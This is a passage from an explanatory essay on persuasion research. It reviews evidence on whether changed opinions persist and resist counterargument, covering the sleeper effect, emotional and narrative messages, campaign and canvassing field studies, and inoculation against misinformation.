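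The short delays limit what these studies can show about persistence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thoughtful readers keep 90% of their change in opinion after two days and other readers keep 60%. After six months the figures might be 60% and 10%, or both might be 10%. A two-day study would give the same result in either case, but the difference would matter to a political campaign or a health service. Thomas Cook and Brian Flay, who reviewed persistence research in 1978, partly defended short studies. They argued that time has no effect by itself and that an experimenter can fit the events that matter into a day. But the experimenter has to know which events those are, and two days in a student's life probably contain fewer reminders, distractions and changes of circumstance than six months.

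### Cues that leave lasting opinions

Some cues seem to produce lasting opinions without much thought. In *All Cues Are Not Created Equal*, Sengupta, Goodstein and Boninger (1997) studied people who had little involvement with an advertisement, as is usual with advertising. They used cues such as brand names and celebrity endorsers, some related to the type of product and others not. Both kinds of cue produced similar attitudes at first, but in two studies the attitudes persisted only when the cue was related to the product.

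This contradicts the simple rule that opinions accepted without thinking soon fade, but it may fit the explanation behind the rule. According to Petty and Cacioppo, thinking makes an opinion last by connecting it to other things in memory, and a related cue may supply such a connection without the thinking. For example, if a tennis champion endorses a racket and a savings account, thinking about rackets may remind a customer of tennis, and so of the champion and the favourable attitude, while nothing about savings accounts would bring her to mind.

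A defender of the original claim could say that the champion's endorsement of the racket is really an argument, since she presumably knows about rackets. That might be right in some cases, but such after-the-fact explanations make the model hard to refute. Sengupta and colleagues set out to study cues in people who were not thinking much, and the similar initial attitudes suggest that the related cues did not simply persuade better from the start. If their interpretation is correct, how long an opinion lasts depends partly on how often people are reminded of its basis in ordinary life. A writer could then seek lasting change by choosing a memorable and fitting cue, without needing to make the reader think.

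### The sleeper effect

Some messages even appear to become more persuasive with time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues compared American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not. The two groups' opinions differed more after nine weeks than after five days, and Hovland called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, statistically combined 72 data sets from 24 reports of later research.

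The usual explanation involves a "discounting cue", or a reason to distrust the message. Suppose Colin finds an article about the car charge convincing, then learns that a bus company paid for it and dismisses it. A month later he may remember the traffic figures without connecting them to the bus company, and come to support the charge. Hovland at first thought that people forgot the source. When experiments showed that they could still name it, he proposed that only the association between the source and the message had weakened. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) suggested instead that the message and the cue have opposite effects on opinion, and that the cue's effect fades faster.

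If so, the sleeper effect supports the persistence claim, although it looks at first like a counterexample. Agreement increases because the cue's effect fades while the arguments' effect remains.

An increase alone does not prove this. An obnoxious source may push people's agreement below that of a control group that read nothing, and the later rise may only return them to where they started. Pratkanis and colleagues also describe a "relative" sleeper effect, in which the effect of a message from a low-credibility source decays less than that of a message from a high-credibility source, or does not decay at all. The low-credibility source usually has less effect to begin with, so there is less to lose, and the pattern alone is weak evidence about arguments and cues.

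Charles Gruder and colleagues published more informative data in 1978. In one experiment, five groups received a persuasive message followed by different notes meant to discredit it. Some notes were disclaimers, which declared the conclusion false. Others provoked "reactance", the urge to resist when one feels pushed. The table gives the effect sizes (Cohen's d) that Kumkale and Albarracín calculated.

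| Note after the message | Immediate effect compared with no message | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer that did not repeat the conclusion | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Statement provoking reactance | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Disclaimer that repeated the conclusion | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| Reactance and a disclaimer that repeated the conclusion | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Reactance and a disclaimer that did not repeat it | 0.07 | +0.44 |

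The groups that the notes held back most at first gained most later. Adding the two columns gives every group a total between 0.37 and 0.51, which suggests that the notes had lost most of their influence and the message had not. The sum is only a rough guide, because it ignores any drift in the control group. Part of the pattern is also automatic, because a group whose first score is low by chance will seem to gain more later. But the last two groups' gains were significantly above zero, and those groups had not first fallen noticeably below the control group, so recovery from a boomerang effect cannot explain their gains.

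Across all the data sets, the average increase after a discounting cue was tiny (d = 0.08 or 0.09, depending on a technical assumption), with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.15. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be about 2 points. For comparison, *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites another meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, in which source credibility had an immediate effect of 0.35 or 0.42 on attitudes, depending on the statistical model.

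The effect was larger only when both the arguments and the cue had a strong initial impact. It also helped if the cue came after the message and if people were able and motivated to think. These conditions may explain why earlier researchers found the effect so unreliable that two reviewers recommended in 1973 that the field give up on it. The groups that received a discounting cue had 27 people on average, too few to detect even an effect of 0.20 with any confidence.

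A sleeper effect requires the same person to take the arguments seriously and then reject them because of a cue. This is hard to reconcile with Petty and Cacioppo's view that cues matter less as people think harder. They answer that the order matters, because a reader who already finds the arguments convincing may have trouble ignoring it when they learn that the source is a liar. Joseph Priester and colleagues, including Petty, tested this in 1999 by putting the cue last, and reported a sleeper effect only among people high in need for cognition. In the meta-analysis, the changes for that experiment are 0.61 for people high in the trait and −0.17 for people low in it. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the difference between the two figures is only about one and a half times its standard error. The experiment is weak evidence on its own, though the results in the wider set of studies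 are in the same direction.

*How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) raises a more serious difficulty for the idea that arguments outlast cues. According to the paper, earlier researchers had assumed that people would remember arguments better than sources. But voters may recall that a candidate was once a governor long after they have forgotten what he proposed. So a weak argument could also give people a reason to discount a credible source, and the source might become more persuasive once they had forgotten how weak the argument was.

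In the first experiment, 215 students read two advertisements for an invented student party. Some read strong proposals, such as financial support for students with good results, from candidates who seemed untrustworthy. Others read weak proposals, such as installing cameras so that students could check the queue at the registrar's office, from credible candidates. After the students rated the party, the researchers directed their attention to either the proposals or the candidates by asking questions about them. About 45 minutes later, the students rated the party again.

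In this experiment and two more, attention to the arguments produced the traditional sleeper effect. Attention to the source produced the reverse, with credible sources who gave weak arguments becoming more persuasive over time. What participants recalled at the follow-up helped to explain the difference. Forty-five minutes is a very short time to test whether an opinion lasts, but the same pattern appeared in the last experiment, which used a different topic and a two-week delay.

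These results suggest that information people attended to and can still recall continues to influence them, whether it concerns the issue or the speaker. This is closer to Kruglanski and Thompson's view that depth of processing matters, whatever the type of information, than to Petty and Cacioppo's. It also suggests that Ruth's support for the charge could last if she left the rally with a clear impression of the speaker. Her support should be most likely to fade if she remembers neither the speaker nor the reasons.

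Research on misinformation applies the traditional effect by treating a warning label as the discounting cue. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) found that warnings about fake news helped briefly, but partisan bias returned over time. A correction, like an endorsement, can therefore be a cue whose influence fades.

### What the replication dispute is about

Psychologists who debate whether experiments on the elaboration likelihood model replicate have mostly focused on its predictions about immediate persuasion. Christopher Carpenter's *A Meta-Analysis of the ELM's Argument Quality × Processing Type Predictions* (2015) tested whether strong arguments have a larger advantage over weak ones when people process a message more carefully. The results largely supported this prediction, but they don't show whether opinions changed with little thought fade sooner.

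The best-known failed replication tested the same prediction. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris had reported that argument quality made more difference to people high in need for cognition. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) tried to reproduce this in *Many Labs 3*, which repeated ten well-known findings with a total of more than 3,000 students at 20 universities and online participants. Participants rated strong arguments well above weak ones, but need for cognition did not change the size of that difference.

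Petty and Cacioppo objected that the Many Labs project had departed from the original procedure in ways that should matter under their theory, including shorter messages and a shortened need-for-cognition scale. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu (2017) tested the objection in *Replicating and fixing failed replications*. They randomly assigned people to the Many Labs procedure or to one they considered better, and found the original pattern only with the second.

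Ebersole and colleagues responded by repeating that experiment at nine sites with 1,219 people. The improved procedure again produced the original pattern, although the effect was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues found. The difference between the two procedures was not significant (p = 0.135), so it remains uncertain whether the changes to the procedure restored the effect. Need for cognition does seem to affect how people respond to the quality of arguments, but only slightly in studies of this kind.

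This matters for persistence because Haugtvedt and Petty and the Madrid researchers both used need for cognition as a proxy for how much people thought. If the trait only slightly affects how closely people read, a large difference in persistence after two days probably has another cause as well, or is partly due to chance. The Madrid study had 59 students in its second analysis, so it could easily have overestimated the effect. None of the replications followed people over time, so they could not directly confirm or refute the result.

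Kumkale and Albarracín combined data on change over time from different persuasion studies, and believed they were the first to estimate across studies how much attitude change fades or lasts. But they selected experiments in which people had a reason to distrust the message. Estimating how much faster opinions fade when people have thought little about a trustworthy message would require different studies, preferably large ones that vary how much people think and follow them for months.

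### Advertisements, op-eds and doorstep conversations

Field studies have longer delays and more realistic messages. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber, James Gimpel and colleagues persuaded the campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, to randomise when and how heavily it advertised in different parts of the state in early 2006. They polled about 1,000 voters a day. The advertisements had a strong effect on support for Perry, but it had largely disappeared about a week later. Gerber and colleagues thought "priming", in which an advertisement temporarily brings certain considerations to mind, fitted this result better than voters updating a lasting overall judgement of the candidate.

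Seth Hill, James Lo and colleagues (2013) found a similar but less extreme result in *How Quickly We Forget*, using data from the 2000 American presidential election and lower-level elections in 2006. Most of the effect of advertising decayed quickly, but in the presidential race some of it remained for at least six weeks. Advertising in the lower-level races had a larger immediate effect, which faded faster and more completely. The medium was the same in both cases, so it does not determine the rate of decay by itself.

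The effects of newspaper opinion pieces seem to last longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read one of five op-eds or none. They used one sample of online workers and another of people in professions close to politics and policy. Readers' opinions moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Roughly half of that effect remained after ten days, and little more was lost by the end of a month. Extrapolating from the decay in the first few days would have badly underestimated the effect left after 30 days, which is another reason for caution about the two-day laboratory studies.

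The most durable effects came from conversations. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) studied canvassers in Florida who talked with voters at their doors for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. A control group talked about recycling. Among the 501 voters in the study, those asked to recall being judged became more favourable to transgender people than the control group, and the difference lasted at least three months.

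The effects of a 30-second advertisement, which a viewer may barely notice, lasted about a week. Those of an op-ed, which a reader has to follow, lasted at least a month, and those of a doorstep conversation, in which a voter has to produce thoughts of his own, lasted at least three months. The amount of thought may not explain these differences, because the studies also differ in many other ways.

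| Format | Opinion that researchers measured | How people met the message |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements (Gerber and colleagues) | Support for a candidate | In the course of ordinary viewing, if at all |
| Op-eds (Coppock and colleagues) | Views on particular policies | As a reading task in a survey |
| Doorstep conversations (Broockman and Kalla) | Attitudes to a group of people | In conversation with a stranger, after agreeing to talk |

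Any of these differences could explain the ranking. Voters hear about candidates every day during a campaign, while few people hear much about an obscure policy in the month after they read an op-ed on it. If a viewer sees an advertisement on Monday and the opponent's reply on Tuesday, his support may fall because of the reply rather than the passage of time. The study would then measure resistance to counterargument as well as persistence. The people who open the door to a canvasser and stay to talk may also be unusual, although the control conversation helps make the comparison within that study fair.

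The conversations and advertisements also differ in length and repetition. A ten-minute conversation gives people more to remember than an advertisement, whether or not they weigh any reasons, and it may also be unusual for them. The studies did not measure elaboration in comparable ways either. To isolate the effect of elaboration, a study would have to keep the topic, audience, length and setting the same, vary only how much people think, and check that the immediate effects were equal.

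Kalla and Broockman came closer to a controlled comparison in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), which reports three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers offered only arguments, while others offered the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with the voter and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories reduced hostility slightly (d of about 0.08), and the reduction lasted at least four months.

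This comparison keeps the topic and setting the same, and its result counts against the idea that giving people reasons is the main way to produce lasting change. It does not test whether thought makes a change last, because the conversations with arguments alone produced no measurable change that could persist or fade. The stories may also have made voters think harder, since a voter who describes his own experience has to work out how it relates to someone else's. Or they may have worked mainly through sympathy for the people in them or liking for a canvasser who listened.

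## Why opinions rooted in emotion or stories can last

The voters who exchanged stories with canvassers kept their new attitudes for at least four months. Rocklage and Luttrell (2021), in *Attitudes Based on Feelings*, followed more than 20,000 people in seven studies and found that the more emotional an opinion was at first, the less it changed. Yet only 15% of more than 1,000 people surveyed thought that attitudes based on emotion would be more stable than attitudes based on rational analysis, according to *Opinions and Attitudes Can Last When They Are Based on Emotion*, from the Association for Psychological Science.

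### Gifts, restaurants and an invented animal

The first study began the day after Christmas. Participants thought of three presents and picked adjectives from a list to describe each one. Someone who calls a present "delightful" is reacting more emotionally than someone who calls it "worthwhile", though both are pleased with it. A month later, participants picked adjectives for the presents again.

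To score such words, Rocklage had earlier developed a list of adjectives that judges rated for how positive and how emotional they are. In *On the dominance of attitude emotionality*, Rocklage and Fazio give the example of "perfect" and "magnificent", which are about equally positive, although "magnificent" is much more emotional. Researchers need to separate the two qualities because emotional words also tend to be extreme, and extreme opinions might be stable for other reasons. Rocklage and Luttrell found that emotion predicted stability even when they accounted for other features that make attitudes strong. They found the same pattern in people's opinions of 40 brands.

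The researchers also analysed 75,000 online reviews. According to *Opinions based on feelings are surprisingly stable* (Reynolds, 2021), they collected twelve years of reviews of Chicago restaurants and kept those by people who had reviewed the same place more than once. The more positive emotion a first review expressed, the less the reviewer's star rating changed later. Negative emotion did not predict stability, and extremely negative reviews predicted more change. Perhaps this is because diners who hate a restaurant seldom go back, and those who do may have some reason to expect a better meal.

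These results don't show that emotion made the opinions last. A person who loves her figurine may feel the same delight whenever she sees it, and a good restaurant may keep serving good food. So in the last study, Rocklage and Luttrell created new opinions. Some participants read a touching story about a diver's encounter with a "lemphur", a fictional sea animal. Others read a factual text written like an encyclopedia entry. Over the next few days, those who had read the story changed their attitudes to the lemphur less.

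This experiment is the best evidence in the paper against the idea that emotional persuasion fades. Nobody had an opinion of lemphurs beforehand, so whatever people still felt about them days later came from the text. The emotional text also produced more extreme attitudes, and their stability is more impressive because extreme answers usually drift back towards the average. But a few days is a short time, and the abstract and press release report only that the attitudes changed less, not by how much.

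The two texts also differed in more than emotion, since one was a story and the other a set of facts. The experiment shows that an emotional story can have a more lasting effect than a dry encyclopedia entry, but readers may have thought very little about the entry. Petty and Cacioppo predict that opinions will last when people weigh information that matters to them, and few readers have any reason to weigh facts about an unfamiliar sea animal.

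### A stable opinion is not a lasting effect

Opinions that people see as moral also tend to be more stable. Five surveys asked 1,395 people for their opinions on some of 19 topics, including coffee, gun control and same-sex marriage, and asked them again between a few days and two months later. If two people's first answers differed by 10 points, their second answers differed on average by about 8.5 points when they saw a strong moral basis for their opinions, and by about 7.3 when they saw a weak one. The pattern varied by topic and was reversed for a few, such as coffee and recycling. The difference remained when the analysis separated people's general tendency to moralise from their view of each topic, so it does not seem to arise because people who moralise more also change their minds less.

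Moral convictions often involve strong feelings, so the survey results fit the findings on emotion. But the surveys measured how well a person's first answer predicts the second. They did not try to persuade anyone, so they did not measure how much of a message's effect remains. Suppose a speech moves three listeners' answers from 50, 60 and 70 to 60, 70 and 80, and a month later their answers are back where they started. The answers right after the speech predict the later ones perfectly, although the effect has vanished.

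*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports an experiment on how well the effects of statistics and stories on beliefs last. According to a summary published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, 984 people considered three products. They saw a statistic summarising many reviews for one product, a story (a single review with some detail about the reviewer's experience) for another, and nothing for the third. They stated their beliefs about the products immediately and again a day later. Over that day, the average effect of statistics on beliefs faded by 73% and that of stories by 32%.

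A statistic can therefore persuade more than a story at first but less a day later. If a statistic moved beliefs by 20 points at first and a story by 12, about 5 points of the statistic's effect and 8 of the story's would remain the next day. The statistic's effect fades faster even though it summarises more evidence, so the quality of the evidence does not determine how long the effect lasts. However, the experiment covers only one day, and people had little reason to keep thinking about the products.

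### A false claim in a story

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, studied a longer period. They gave 58 people in Cologne a 19-page story in which a radical group kidnaps a student, but his parents and friends turn out to have staged the kidnapping. The characters mention 16 supposed facts, half of them true and half false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated statements on the topics of the supposed facts immediately, and the other half two weeks later.

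The table shows how far the story's readers differed from the control group on nine-point scales. In the first two rows, a negative number means the readers agreed less with the truth.

| Measure | Tested immediately | Tested after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth, after false claims | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Agreement with the truth, after true claims | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Certainty, after false claims | −0.21 | −0.05 |
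| Certainty, after true claims | +0.38 | +0.12 |

The false claims seem to have had nearly twice as much influence after two weeks. Appel and Richter take the elaboration likelihood model to predict otherwise, because people reading for pleasure have little reason to evaluate facts that characters mention in passing. Readers who enjoy thinking were also no less susceptible than others.

The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The increase for false claims is 0.27 points, only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The statistically significant result is that the gap between true and false claims widened from 0.34 to 0.76, partly because the true claims also gained some influence. Appel and Richter also conclude that readers' certainty returned to normal after two weeks, because true and false claims had significantly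 different effects on certainty at first but not later. This is the mistake Gelman described, and their direct test of whether that difference had changed was not significant (p = 0.32).

The evidence that the effect lasted is much clearer. After two weeks, the readers' beliefs still differed significantly from the control group's, and dropout cannot explain the difference because all 81 participants came back.

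### Do stories outlast other messages?

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments, nearly all about health, that compared a story with a message such as a factual brochure. Stories were slightly more persuasive immediately (d = 0.14) and after delays averaging about two months (d = 0.16). The advantage appeared in attitudes and intentions at both times and in behaviour at the follow-up. It did not appear clearly in beliefs, which Appel and Richter had measured.

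These figures measure the difference in effect between two kinds of message, not the share of each effect that lasts. Suppose stories have an initial effect of 0.50 and brochures 0.36, and two months later the effects are 0.20 and 0.06. The difference is still 0.14, but stories have kept 40% of their effect and brochures about 17%. So if the difference stays the same while both effects shrink, stories keep a larger share of their effect.

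But the data don't establish that the gap stays the same. If both kinds of message had lost half their effect, the gap would have fallen to 0.07, which is within the confidence interval for the delayed result (0.06 to 0.26). Oschatz and Marker also found that the advantage was about 0.002 smaller for each additional day of delay (p = 0.037). Over 60 days that adds up to about 0.12, most of the advantage, although they describe the daily change as close to zero. This comparison is between different studies, so it is only weak evidence that stories lose their advantage over time.

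A larger analysis found little difference between stories and other messages. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on radio dramas, television and films. Fourteen of these compared a story with the same content in a form that was not a story, and the stories had no significant advantage. The rest compared a story with no message or an unrelated one. The average effect was 0.27 standard deviations when researchers measured it immediately and 0.20 when they waited more than a day.

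The averages of 0.27 and 0.20 suggest that people kept about three quarters of the effect, but the two averages come from different sets of studies. For example, all the online experiments measured outcomes immediately, while many later measurements came from field experiments, which tend to find smaller effects. Rahmani and colleagues note that almost every study that measured both short-term and long-term effects found a decline. Some effects were still present after more than a year. The effects of stories therefore usually seem to last but shrink, and Appel and Richter's growing effect is an exception.

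### Why feelings and stories might stay in mind

One possible reason is that feelings come to mind quickly. Rocklage and Fazio asked people for snap judgements of things that might provoke mixed feelings, such as skydiving, which can seem exciting and terrifying. When people's good and bad reactions conflicted, their judgements tended to follow the more emotional one. Their judgements were also more consistent when their reactions were more emotional. Rocklage and Fazio suggest that people treat a feeling as better evidence of their own attitude than a fact about the object, because the feeling comes from themselves. If the same feeling determines someone's answer every time a pollster calls, the opinion will look stable even if the person never thinks through the reasons for it.

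Stories may also leave vivid images. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to judge four hypothetical companies each from an analyst's recommendation, sometimes with a short story that supported it. Participants then learned that two of the recommendations were about different companies and so should not have affected their judgement. Those recommendations still moved beliefs by about 1 percentage point on their own and by 4.2 with a story. More neutral stories had no additional effect, which suggests that the effect came from the stories' favourable or unfavourable tone and not from detail alone.

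People also reported more vivid images of the company after a discredited story. When they described the company aloud, their tone of voice matched the story's direction about twice as strongly as it matched a bare recommendation's. Musolff and colleagues think that the story reminds people of similar companies, and that they can discard the recommendation but not the impression these memories leave. The researchers measured these effects immediately, so the results may explain how a story influences people but don't show that the influence lasts.

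A third explanation is absorption, which psychologists call transportation. Readers absorbed in a story do not stop to dispute what it says, and they may remember its events somewhat as they remember their own experiences. Oschatz and Marker tested whether absorption explained the advantage of stories over other messages. It seemed to explain very little of the immediate advantage and no detectable part of the later one. However, only seven studies had suitable data, too few to detect a small contribution reliably.

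Absorbed readers may also keep thinking about a story for days and notice related information they would otherwise have ignored. This would be elaboration, even though it happens after reading, so a lasting effect would then support Petty and Cacioppo's explanation.

Alternatively, readers may forget that a claim came from fiction. A reader who meets a surprising claim about exercise in a thriller has reason to doubt it, but two weeks later may remember the claim but not its source. This is the sleeper effect, and the discounting cue is the knowledge that the story is fiction. Appel and Richter did not test whether forgetting or absorption produced their result, but they suggest testing forgetting by reminding readers of the source just before the follow-up. If forgetting the source made the effect grow, the reminder should prevent the growth.

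### What the feeling is about

The evidence contradicts the general claim that emotional messages and stories change opinions only briefly, but an opinion that rests on a passing mood may still fade. In the studies of gifts, brands and restaurants, people had feelings about the thing itself, and those feelings could return whenever they used it or thought about it. A mood that comes from music or a cheerful crowd has no such connection to a policy. None of these studies used an unrelated mood to change people's opinions and then checked whether the change lasted.

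Petty and Briñol (2015) point out that a relevant emotion can serve as an argument when people think hard, so a lasting emotional opinion is a problem for the elaboration likelihood model only if people formed it with little thought. Stories can also contain reasons, which makes them hard to classify as surface appeal. If Colin had read a story about a night nurse who cannot afford the car charge and has no bus home, he might have felt sorry for her, but he would also have learned of a cost missing from the traffic figures. The readers in Cologne likewise took in specific claims about the world, and a false claim can still be an argument by Petty and Cacioppo's definition.

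None of these experiments compared an emotional message with careful thought on a topic that mattered to participants, after checking that both had changed opinions equally. So the persistence claim could still hold for opinions that people form with little thought and from feelings unrelated to the subject. Whether it applies to Ruth depends on what moved her at the rally. If it was the music and cheering, she may have little reason to support the charge a month later. But if the speaker moved her by describing a child with asthma who lives beside the ring road, she may remember that child whenever she walks past the traffic, and her support could last as long as Colin's.

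## Which changed opinions withstand counterargument

The psychologist William McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, studied beliefs that may last only because nobody challenges them. He called them cultural truisms, which nearly everyone in a society accepts and hardly anyone hears disputed, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He assumed that people avoid arguments against their beliefs, and that they almost never encounter arguments against truisms. This leaves them confident but unprepared to defend these beliefs, like someone raised in a germ-free environment who has no immunity to viruses.

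He gave 168 students at the University of Illinois passages of about 600 words on four health beliefs, telling them that he was developing a test of analytic ability. They then rated each belief on a 15-point scale. On average, they rated beliefs they had read nothing about at 12.44 and beliefs they had read an attack on at 9.94. Five minutes of reading had lowered the ratings by 2.5 points, even though most of the students had probably held these beliefs since childhood. They still leaned towards agreement, since the midpoint of the scale is 8.

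### Practice at answering objections

McGuire tested two ways of protecting these beliefs. A supportive defence gave two arguments for the belief, while a refutational defence mentioned two objections and refuted them in detail. He called the protection "immunisation", and later researchers call this kind of refutation "inoculation". The table gives average ratings from students who read a defence and then an attack.

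| Defence before the attack | After an attack with the objections already refuted | After an attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments only | Does not apply | 10.54 |
| Refutations only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutations protected a belief almost completely against the objections they answered, but did nothing against new ones. Supporting arguments alone gave no reliable protection. Students who read both kinds of passage resisted new objections nearly as well as familiar ones. McGuire proposed that reading a refutation makes people realize their belief is open to attack, so they become interested in reasons for it, which the supporting arguments then supply. In two earlier studies, refutations had also protected beliefs against new objections, but the attack had come days later. He suggested that those students had used the time to find their own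 reasons.

Students who read the supporting arguments without any attack rated the belief 13.48, about a point above the untouched level, while the refutations alone produced no such increase. Yet the supporting arguments gave less protection against the objections most likely to come up. McGuire concluded that how much a message directly strengthens a belief is a poor guide to how well the belief will withstand an attack.

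In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published in 1961. None of the original truisms was still a truism among the Dutch students in their pilot test, so they used beliefs about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. The 679 students in the experiment read refutations of counterarguments, supporting arguments or neither, and two to seven days later they read an attack on each belief. Belief fell by 1.40 points among those who had read refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read neither.

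The supporting arguments again raised belief the most at first but did not protect it from the attack. However, belief in this group could fall further because it started higher, at 13.38 compared with 12.91 for the inoculated group. After the attack, the inoculated students were only about half a point above the others. Fransen and colleagues also excluded 188 students who scored below 10 on either belief. They measured those scores after the students had read the defences, which had already affected belief slightly, so the exclusions may have made the groups a little less comparable. For antibiotics alone, inoculation was not significantly better than reading nothing.

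These experiments suggest that what people think about matters, as well as how much they think. A persuasive article usually offers a supportive defence, giving reasons for only one side. While reading one, Colin also raised and answered an objection about shift workers. Another reader might have spent just as long working out how much cleaner the air would be. Petty and Cacioppo would say that both had elaborated, but only Colin would have practised refuting an objection. The difference may be smaller for the car charge than for toothbrushing, because people expect arguments about traffic policy. McGuire thought that supporting arguments would protect controversial beliefs better than they protected truisms, because people would see why they needed the arguments.

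### How long the protection lasts

A defence only helps if people still remember it when they meet the objection. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 participants to measure how quickly inoculation wears off. In one, people read a text that prepared them for false claims about the scientific consensus on climate change. They then saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet, either immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later. Without the preparation, the petition lowered people's estimates of how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet from 84% to 80%.

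The difference between prepared and unprepared people was 0.74 standard deviations when the petition followed immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. Rereading the text after 8 days improved people's memory of it three weeks later, but did not make them more motivated to resist misinformation. Across the experiments, how much people remembered of the preparation best predicted how long its effect lasted. So resistance can depend on persistence. People may keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons they would have used to defend it, and an attack that failed in the first week may then succeed in the second month.

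The text must have persuaded the prepared participants directly as well as protecting them, because their estimates rose from 85% to 92% even though they had just seen the petition. To separate these effects, researchers have to measure belief between the defence and the attack. Fransen and colleagues did this, and they complain that many inoculation studies do not.

In another experiment, people played a game in which they spread invented misinformation on a simulated social network. Playing it lowered their reliability ratings of misleading posts by 0.78 standard deviations at first and by 0.24 nine days later, when the effect was no longer significant. Maertens and colleagues conclude that the effect of games seems to wear off faster than that of texts and videos. But the difference may be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the game after nine days runs from about zero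 to 0.50, which includes the text's 0.38 at a similar delay. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) report similar timescales in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, citing several recent studies in which warnings and labels lost their protective effect within one or two weeks, and a meta-analysis in which inoculation weakened after about two weeks.

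### When a second message contradicts the first

McGuire's students were defending old beliefs, but a direct test of the resistance claim has to change people's opinions first and then attack the new ones. Haugtvedt and Petty did this in the second experiment of *Personality and Persuasion*. They gave people a message about the safety of a food additive, then immediately a second message contradicting it. The first message changed the beliefs of people high and low in need for cognition to a similar extent, but those high in the trait kept more of the change after the second. Other differences between the two groups could explain this, as with the persistence result from the same paper.

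In a later experiment, Petty, Haugtvedt, Heesacker and Cacioppo influenced how much participants thought about a message by varying whether the issue would affect them (reviewed in Wegener et al., 2004, *Multiple Routes to Resisting Attitude Change*). Everyone read a message with strong arguments and three expert sources, and people with and without a stake in the issue ended up with equally extreme opinions. When everyone then read a weak case for the opposite view, those without a stake changed their minds more.

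Wegener and colleagues point out that a critic could explain this result without relying on the strength of the first opinion, since the experiment might show only that careful readers notice a weak argument. People who read arguments closely will favour the side with the better ones, which was always the first, while people who go by sources will find experts on both sides and may drift towards the middle.

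Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, dealt with this objection by using two messages that earlier readers had found equally strong. In one study, participants read a case for building nuclear power stations and a case against, in either order. Some believed the stations might be built in their own or neighbouring states, and others believed the sites were far away. The first message had more influence on the final opinions of participants who believed the stations might be built nearby, while the second had more influence on the others. Those who believed the stations might be nearby also listed more counterarguments to the second message.

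This is the best evidence here for the resistance claim, because each message was the initial argument for some people and the counterargument for others. But people who expected a power station nearby had a reason to read both messages carefully, so their resistance could have come from the effort they put into criticising the second message rather than from anything about the opinion they already had. A study could separate these explanations by varying how much people think about the first message and then having everyone read the second under the same conditions.

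*Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* (Lindenberger, 2025) tested whether thinking more about a first message helps the resulting opinion withstand an opposing one. In the first of two experiments, 180 Canadian students read a case for legal cannabis and then a case against it. Some had to keep a complicated abstract picture in mind while reading the first case, to limit how much they could think about it. The experiment also manipulated how much thought the students believed they had given the first case, because that belief might strengthen resistance by itself. Resistance did not clearly differ between the groups. The second experiment varied actual and perceived thought independently, and again neither clearly increased resistance. If anything, students who believed they had thought hard resisted slightly less.

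Lindenberger suggests that the manipulations may have been too weak, which is plausible where the task was to hold a picture in memory. Students in Canada had probably also heard arguments about cannabis before, so a few minutes of distraction may not have changed the basis of their opinions much. These results do not refute the resistance claim, but any advantage from a little extra thought seems hard to produce in an experiment, at least on a familiar topic.

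People can also resist an attack without thinking. In an experiment that Wegener and colleagues describe, students read a strong case for a comprehensive exam from a Princeton professor and then a weak case against it. When the weak case came from a credible source, students without a stake in the exam changed their minds more than those with a stake, as before. When it came from a university janitor, both groups changed relatively little. The students without a stake had apparently rejected the attack because of its source, just as they had probably accepted the first message because of its source. Ruth might likewise reject a poor argument from a neighbour she dislikes but accept an equally poor one from a neighbour she finds charming.

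Style can provoke the same kind of rejection. Bruns and colleagues showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about climate change, with or without techniques such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to authority. Overall, the techniques lowered agreement, mainly with the true statements. Name-calling and phrases that cut off discussion, such as "It's that simple", lowered agreement with both true and false statements. Some readers evidently resisted a true claim because they disliked the wording.

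### Becoming surer by resisting

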